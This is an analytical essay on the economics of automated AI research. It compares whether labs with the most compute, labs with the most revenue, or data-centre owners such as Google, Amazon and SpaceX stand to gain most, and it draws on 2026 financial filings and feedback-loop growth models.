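Anthropic has recently had to pay heavily for extra capacity. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), short-term compute contracts turned the company's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The amended filing for its share sale lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments. Customer and research demand both contribute to the shortage, and the quarterly totals don't separate them.

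A lab with ten times the chips of its rival can run ten times as many AI researchers and still give each of them as much experiment compute as the rival does. (Economists' estimates differ on how far AI researchers could manage with fewer experiments.) The advantage is greatest if AI takes over research completely. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI systems fully improve themselves and only compute limits the pace. A lab could then no longer make up for a shortage of chips by hiring better people than its rivals.

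The software feedback loop could weaken this argument if it became strong enough to sustain itself without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it isn't that strong yet. It would need each one-point rise in a model's score on a broad index of capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been growing. They note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute in the past. Their estimate is based on gains reported by engineers and is very uncertain, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. For now, the estimate suggests that labs still need more chips or more people to keep progress accelerating.

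### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In his April 2026 essay, Ho asks whether labs like MiniMax and Z.ai could use chips efficiently enough to catch up. He argues that this depends on whether a source of efficiency helps labs with less compute more than labs with more. If a new method helps both equally, a lab with a tenth of the compute stays just as far behind.

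A poorer lab can narrow the gap in other ways, but it could overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods. Having few chips may help, because it gives a lab a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a rich lab may hesitate to try an unproven method on a huge training run. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model uses and to simplify reinforcement learning.

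Ho still expects the richer labs to invent more. They can run more experiments, gain more from methods that need scale, and pay more for talent. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half as much as one at OpenAI or Anthropic even after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including modern language models built on the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models.

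This record is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. OpenAI and Google also had exceptional researchers, and a lab's earlier breakthroughs can attract both talent and money for chips. High salaries don't isolate the effect either, since a rich lab could pay them without having more chips. If AI takes over most research, a lab should gain less from paying high salaries but keep its advantage from experiments.

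Ho doubts that copying would close the rest of the gap, because the leaders also learn from the labs behind them, and training on a stronger model's outputs probably cuts the compute needed several-fold, not tenfold. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving theirs. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, so they evidently can't simply copy a finished training method.

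Ho concludes that compute matters most in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. He admits the evidence is limited, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could prove him wrong.

Ho tentatively guessed that the gap in compute between American and Chinese labs had stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the gap in capabilities had too. American companies were building data centres rapidly, while export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips. Ho thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Later, smuggling, rented capacity or better Chinese chips could narrow it. But automated research might widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because leading labs can run more copies of better AI researchers.

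### Good models from fewer chips

Labs with far less compute have stayed close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, the first reasoning model. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at cybersecurity tasks. According to Epoch AI, it matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

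Compute can still give a lab a large advantage when its rivals are only months behind, because frontier models improve so quickly. Davidson and Houlden assumed that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms would be 12 months behind. A lag of six to seven months means having 3.2 to 3.8 times less effective compute. So if Z.ai had a tenth of a leading lab's compute, it made up for roughly a factor of three, partly by learning from its rivals. That would be an impressive gain in efficiency, but Z.ai would still need more than three times as much effective compute to match the leader.

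This comparison is rough because the lag covers only cybersecurity, and Z.ai may be further behind or closer in other subjects. Training compute also differs from a lab's total budget. A poorer lab can concentrate its chips on one model, while a richer lab uses many of its chips to serve customers and develop other products.

A stronger objection to the compute view is that some labs had plenty of chips and used them badly. Ho thinks xAI's Grok 4, like Grok 3, was probably inefficient for its size. SpaceX, which now runs the AI business behind Grok, has expanded its data centres rapidly, but it rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI reports. If more chips automatically produced a better lab, SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep them all for its own models. Renting them out makes sense if rivals can earn more from the same chips and will pay accordingly.

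The contest between OpenAI and Anthropic supports the same conclusion, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI while spending less on compute. If the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on research compute and serving customers in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, about half of what OpenAI's plan would imply for that period.

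Spending can be a poor guide to research compute, because labs pay different prices for chips and OpenAI also needs compute to serve its large consumer business. OpenAI's advantage in research compute may have been much smaller than its advantage in total spending, and a rival's lead of a few months in methods would have offset even a twofold gap.

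## The case for the lab that earns the most from automating other work

A lab with enough revenue can buy more compute as its sales grow, without first persuading investors. On this view, the lab that earns the most from automating other people's work, such as programming, ends up with the most compute, even if it started with fewer chips than its rivals.

### The revenue-compute loop, link by link

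The first step in the argument is that more capable models bring in more sales. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). When a model can finish longer tasks, customers give it more of them, and each one uses more tokens. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical threshold around late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and that this set off a surge in spending.

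The number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. According to Rijo, Anthropic also puts its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, meaning that the same customers now pay about nine times what they paid a year ago.

Sales then pay for compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned just under 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars. Over the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Because it rented nearly all of its compute, it spent only about $0.5 billion of that on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.4 billion available for more chips. The extra compute comes with a delay, though, because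 data centres take time to build.

In the last link, the lab uses compute to improve capability by running experiments, AI researchers and larger training runs. It can also spend sales revenue on better training data.

Each cycle of this loop takes longer than a cycle of the software feedback loop, because customers have to change how they work and someone has to install the chips their money buys.

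### How strong the loops have to be

Cunningham and colleagues put this loop and the software feedback loop into one model. Their variable Y can stand for the output of a whole economy or for the revenue of a single AI company, which is the relevant reading here. This loop is also more plausible at the scale of a single company, because one company can buy more chips without driving up their price much.

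The model needs some notation. ε(X, Z) is the percentage change in X when Z rises by one per cent. C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the speed at which A improves. T is training compute and D is data. E is experiment compute, and K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating without outside help if the strengths of three loops add up to more than one:

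core loop + scaling loop + discovery loop > 1

| Loop | Route | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI | ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |
| Scaling | Better AI sells more, and the money buys training compute and data | ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] |
| Discovery | Better AI sells more, and the money buys experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms | ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

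The core loop is the software feedback loop. The other two are economic, and both contain ε(Y, C), the response of revenue to capability, so both would disappear if better AI brought in no extra revenue. The divisor, 1 − ε(Ȧ, A), is the same as β in Davidson and Houlden's equation. It is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger divisor weakens the two loops that depend on finding better algorithms.

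A simplified example shows why the total has to exceed one. In a loop with a strength of 0.4, a first gain of 10 per cent leads to a second of 4 per cent and a third of 1.6 per cent, and the sum levels off at about 17 per cent. At a strength of 0.9, the gains add up to about 100 per cent before they fade. Above one, each gain is larger than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues take the condition from a more general theory by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* The theory covers any network of stocks, such as algorithms, chips and data, that help one another grow. A matrix records how much a one per cent increase in each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies an initial increase, is greater than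 one.

Loops that are too weak separately can pass this test together. Suppose that one per cent more algorithmic efficiency speeds up both algorithmic progress and chip purchases by 0.6 per cent, and that one per cent more chips speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6 per cent and chip purchases by 0.2 per cent. The algorithm loop alone would have a strength of 0.6 and the chip loop alone 0.2, both well short of one. The eigenvalue of the two together is 1.03, just above the threshold of one.

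The condition assumes that spending on every input rises in proportion to revenue. It also leaves out delays. Two labs with equally strong loops would both accelerate, but the one that could install its chips a year sooner would be well ahead.

### Calibrating the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop. They rewrite its strength as the product of three numbers:

core loop = return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5

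The return to research is Davidson's ratio r, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so r is 1. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the common benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The 6.5 comes from a regression of that score on training compute and means that tripling effective compute adds about seven points. For the core loop to reach a strength of one by itself, each point has to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives the 15 per cent threshold.

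Cunningham and colleagues measure the gain by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. An average gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

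At 9 per cent a point, the core loop has a strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6. The two economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4 to bring the total to 1.

Both numbers are unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. If the true figure at Anthropic were twofold, each point would be worth about 4 per cent, the core loop's strength would be about 0.3, and sales would have to supply 0.7. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research as a whole.

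Other errors could make the core loop stronger than the calibration suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the strength rises to just over 0.9. At tenfold it is about 1.2, and progress would accelerate without any help from customers. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs implies a lower return to research, so the estimates of 0.9 and 1.2 may be too high.

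### Could sales supply the rest?

Nobody has a good estimate of how revenue responds to capability. The missing 0.4 means that a lab getting 10 per cent more compute and data would have to end up with about 4 per cent more revenue.

Past growth makes that look easy. Epoch AI's fitted trends show revenue growing about tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI after each lab first reached $1 billion a year. Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If extra compute had caused all the extra revenue, 10 per cent more compute would have meant about 17 per cent more revenue at Anthropic and 11 per cent more at OpenAI. Compute would need to account for only about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue growth rate, or a little over a third of OpenAI's, to supply the missing 0.4.

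It is unclear how much of the revenue growth this loop accounts for. Some of the growth came from better algorithms, which the core loop already counts. Some came from customers who were slow to adopt AI and would have bought it anyway, which is why You and Bye expect that revenue would still grow for a while if models stopped improving. Anthropic also took business from OpenAI, which makes the loop look stronger at Anthropic than it is across the industry.

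The evidence from outside the labs is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They also cite research finding that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them, so a lab can create a lot of value without earning much of it.

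The model is also difficult to apply to a single firm because labs have paid for much of their compute with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that Y could stand for a lab's whole budget instead of its revenue. A better AI model then helps a lab attract both customers and investors. That makes the loop stronger, but the lab with the highest sales doesn't necessarily have the largest budget.

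### Skill at research that doesn't sell

The model so far treats capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds the core loop.

Algorithms can then improve faster and faster while the products hardly change. For broad capability to accelerate as well, a different sum has to exceed one:

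ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + superelasticity > 1

C₁ is narrow capability. The superelasticity measures how the benefit of better algorithms for broad capability changes as algorithms improve, and it is negative if that benefit shrinks. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Algorithmic progress accelerates, because 1.2 is more than one, but broad capability does not, because the total of all three terms is 0.9, which is less than one.

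A lab could be the best in the world at automating AI research and have little to sell. This could happen if AI became better than people at optimising training code but lacked the data to learn, for example, how to run a company's accounts. Good judgement in an office is much harder to score than the speed of a training run, which computers can check automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term. The lab would then have to rely on investors, or hope that its research eventually produced something customers wanted.

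So far, the ability to automate AI research has overlapped a great deal with the ability to automate other work. Coding is central to AI research, and coding agents also seem to have driven the surge in sales. An improvement that helps Anthropic's researchers can lead to a better product within months. The overlap may shrink as labs try to sell to people who don't write software.

You and Bye mention a model relating AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research, proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If the two move together, outsiders could use revenue as a rough guide to research automation, which they mostly can't observe. But a correlation wouldn't show that revenue was paying for the progress, because better coding agents raise both revenue and research automation. And if narrow capability advanced faster than broad capability, revenue would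 be a poor guide to what was happening inside the labs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (their recent revenue scaled to a full year) was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $6.5 billion a year later. It rose from $30 billion in January 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye point out that tech companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

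When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives. If a customer paid $100 and the platform kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. This difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's and, as Anthropic's share rises, slightly inflates the growth of their combined revenue.

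Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and had not risen by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Their combined run rate was therefore about $131 billion at the end of October, a quarter more than about three months earlier. At that pace it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with a yearly rate of 7.5-fold between January and August.

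Anthropic's accounts allow a closer look at the link between sales and compute:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 | −$0.57 billion |

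(The first quarter's figures are the difference between the totals for the first half and the second quarter. The first-half compute bill, $8.945 billion, appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).)

In the second quarter, revenue grew by $6.8 billion and the compute bill by $2.3 billion, which is about $3 of extra revenue per extra dollar of compute. In the third, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and the compute bill by $4.3 billion, which is only about $1.25 per dollar. Some of the compute was for research that could earn money only later, and short-term contracts pushed up the bill.

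The third-quarter loss makes the business look worse than it was. It includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted margin, which also leaves out pay in shares, fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Over a full year, the link between sales and compute still looks strong. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, while the compute bill was about five times as high.

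Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for the company's products, including its coding agent Claude Code, is nearing saturation. If so, the loop would weaken just as Anthropic's large compute commitments came due.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, worried about how Anthropic stored data from its Fable model, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. October's figures fit this explanation better than saturation. The run rate of $81 billion was about a fifth higher than annualized third-quarter revenue, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes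 the rise as a one-month surge. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that growth may slow sharply.

OpenAI's sales grew about as fast as Anthropic's in the third quarter but covered a much smaller share of its costs. Its revenue rose by nearly half, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while its operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned, compared with about $1.03 at Anthropic. The accounting difference exaggerates this contrast but can't plausibly explain most of it. OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of what it spends.

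The history of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, is evidence against the view that the highest earner can count on pulling ahead. At the start of 2025, OpenAI earned more than five times as much as Anthropic, but by the end of July 2026 Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. Even Anthropic seems not to have foreseen this. Epoch AI notes reports that the company expected revenue to grow fourfold at most in 2026, but its run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months. High revenue can pay for the next round of compute, but it did not keep OpenAI ahead of a rival with a more useful product and investors willing to support it.

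### Chips for customers or chips for research

A lab with outside funding and no customers could use all its chips to improve its models, and might overtake a competitor that used some of its chips to serve millions of people.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, the cost of serving customers seems modest when a lab can buy more chips. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, or at most about $3 billion, went on serving customers, and its sales were $16.3 billion. That is more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute used to serve customers. Staff, cloud platforms and other costs take a large part of that revenue, but what remains can be enough to pay for more than one research chip for each chip that serves customers.

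A rival that had as many chips as Anthropic but sold nothing would have at most 1.5 times as much compute for research. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, with equal research labour, its software would improve up to 20 per cent faster. But it would have to raise $16.3 billion from investors every six months to match Anthropic's revenue, and more as Anthropic grew.

The objection is stronger when chips are scarce. A lab can't spend its revenue on capacity that nobody has built yet, so in the short run it has to choose between its customers and its researchers. Anthropic's short-term contracts show how expensive it can be to avoid that choice. If research automation suddenly made each chip far more valuable inside the lab, a company might do better to turn customers away, even though it would lose the revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

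Anthropic has the highest revenue of any lab, but it doesn't treat sales alone as enough. Mowshowitz reads its share-sale filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic is thus betting that the software feedback loop will decide the race, and using revenue from its customers to help fund that work.

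### Falling prices

Customers may also stop paying much for what a lab can already do. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 at launch would cost about $28 after six months and less than $8 after a year. If competition forces prices down as fast as costs, a lab that stops improving would have to sell 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue level.

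Frontier labs have mostly escaped this, probably because customers keep moving to better models instead of paying less for old ones. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47. Falling costs also help labs, because serving the same customer with fewer chips leaves more chips for research.

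Rapid price declines do mean that a lab's revenue depends on staying ahead. In the third quarter, OpenAI offered competitive new models and agents and cut prices aggressively (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its sales to businesses doubled in three months.

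## The case for the companies that own the data centres

Data centre owners that rent chips to labs can make money whichever lab is ahead. When OpenAI cut its prices in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth slowed, but Anthropic's compute bill still rose by $4.3 billion. Automated AI research should help the owners, because it gives every lab a reason to want more chips, and chips take time to make and install. As long as demand stays ahead of supply, the owners can charge more.

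### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total, thanks to the TPU chips it designs. Independent labs own very little. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only major stand-alone lab that owned most of the compute it used.

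Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, and perhaps half of that went to their own frontier labs. Much of the remaining compute probably ran smaller developers' models, or systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

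Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's speed relative to the H100, a common Nvidia chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Between 12 and 16 million of those were running, depending on how long installation takes.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
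| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.8 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed it had at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of GB200s alone would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, which gives the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. It got almost the same answer by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill by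 typical rental prices.

The Anthropic figure is less reliable, because the capacity behind it, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Google doesn't say how much compute DeepMind has, so Epoch AI works down from the whole company:

5.0 million owned × 69% installed × 46% used by DeepMind = 1.6 million

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Some of that half runs DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of Google Cloud's half and 57 per cent of the other half. That comes to 46 per cent of Google's AI compute, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

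Estimates of ownership are somewhat firmer. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's reported spending.

### Google: lab, chips and cash in one company

Google pays less for compute than any lab that rents it. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44 per cent less per hour than a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that an H100-equivalent probably costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour, compared with the $1.30 to $1.60 that outside customers were paying in August 2025.

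Suppose a customer pays $10 for work that takes four H100-hours. If compute costs Google $1 an hour, it has $6 left after paying for it. An independent lab that rents at $1.50 an hour has $4 left. If the lab made the sale through a cloud company's platform and gave up half of that margin, it would have $2.

Google's cheaper chips also lower the cost of its research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Epoch AI thinks the cheaper chips could well have given DeepMind more research compute than OpenAI had.

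Google can also use the results of automated research in more places. If its AI researchers got one per cent more work out of every chip, the gain across Google's installed fleet would equal about 34,000 extra H100s. The same discovery would have given Anthropic the equivalent of about 12,000 extra H100s at the end of 2025. Google can also apply what it learns from training Gemini to the design of the next TPU, while a lab that rents its chips has less influence over their design.

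### Amazon and Microsoft: rent, fees and shares

Amazon has its own models, called Nova, but Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, describes it as having chosen to concentrate on selling computing capacity to others. Amazon and Google both make money from Anthropic in three ways.

The simplest argument is that these companies collect rent. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the capacity is delivered (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

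The cloud companies also take a share of the revenue when customers buy Claude through their platforms, as many businesses prefer to do because they already have accounts there. These sales grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

The platforms' cut has grown too. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) reports that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their platforms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that resell its products, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic's entire sales and marketing budget was $120 million a year earlier, so the total fees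 must have been close to $2.7 billion. Platform sales came to about $7.8 billion, so if nearly all the fees went to the cloud platforms, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar.

The reported split between the companies would explain the increase. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic gives its cloud partners about half of its gross margin on these sales (the revenue left after paying for the compute that serves the customer). A cut of 16 cents would then imply a margin of 32 per cent, and a cut of 35 cents a margin of 70 per cent. Under this arrangement, when Anthropic's researchers find a cheaper way to run Claude, the platform owner gets about half of the saving on every sale it handles.

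Of each dollar that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, about 55 cents went on compute and infrastructure and about 17 cents on channel partners. A cloud company can receive both kinds of payment from a single sale. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Google Cloud and Anthropic runs the model on Google's chips, Google might keep a $35 fee and receive up to $30 in rent, which would be the whole cost of the compute. So Google can recover up to about two-thirds of a sale that Gemini loses to Claude, as long as the customer stays on Google's platform.

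Shares have brought in far more than fees. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, sets out what the two largest cloud investors held at that price:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the sale price | $161 billion | $147 billion |
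| Amount invested | $18 billion | $33 billion |
| Gain on paper | $143 billion | $114 billion |
| Minimum rent Anthropic has promised | $110 billion over 10 years | $121 billion over 7 years |

Amazon's paper gain exceeds ten years of minimum rent, and the rent has to cover the cost of the data centres. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, but it has kept an ownership cap that prevents this.

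The owners may not owe these gains to their data centres, since an investment fund that had bought the same shares on the same terms would have made the same profit. But data centres helped Amazon and Google get those terms. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes an agreement in which Amazon promised investment and Anthropic promised more than $100 billion of cloud spending. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon releases part of the money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Some of the investment therefore returns to Amazon as cloud spending.

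Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic don't give them control, because the shares carry no votes and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Google can still put some financial pressure on the company, since it has promised up to $20 billion more and can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

Microsoft has a different arrangement with OpenAI. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, it used to pay for the chips and pass on 20 cents of each dollar to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, it has passed on nothing since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, so Microsoft now benefits from OpenAI's research on those sales without paying a share. Microsoft also charges OpenAI for the compute that OpenAI uses directly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, mostly with Microsoft.

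### SpaceX: a lab that rents to its rivals

SpaceX owns two large data centre sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It also owns SpaceXAI, the lab that trains the Grok models. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

More deals followed, and by October Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That would be about 46% of Anthropic's October sales rate of about $6.75 billion a month, and almost as much as its average monthly bill for all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

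Google was also due to rent chips, paying SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 of them, presumably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. In August 2025 the best Blackwell chips cost about $4 an hour on a three-year contract. The Google deal may include services that the older price doesn't, but a nearly threefold difference suggests that SpaceX could charge a large premium for a big block of chips available soon.

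SpaceX has therefore found a way to profit from automated research without having the best AI researchers. But its income is less secure than Amazon's. After short initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper capacity, and SpaceX could take the chips back if Grok needed them.

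### What ownership is worth in a shortage

A company that owns data centres can decide who gets new chips. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They may also favour other labs they have invested in. Amazon, for example, has invested $50 billion in OpenAI. The suppliers can also see how much compute Anthropic needs and what it charges on their platforms, which could help them compete with it.

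Owners also pay what a chip costs them rather than the market price of renting it. A company with its own spare chips would not have needed the expensive short-term compute that Anthropic rented in the third quarter, though by using them it would have given up the chance to rent them out at the same high price.

The choice between using compute and renting it out is probably the most valuable part of ownership. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1 an hour and rents for $3. The owner should keep the chip if its own lab can do $5 worth of research in that hour, but rent it to a better lab if its own can do only $2 worth. Owners don't have to know in advance whether their own lab will be good. If automated research makes an hour of compute more valuable to the leading lab, that lab will pay more for it, and the owner can profit even if its own researchers have fallen behind.

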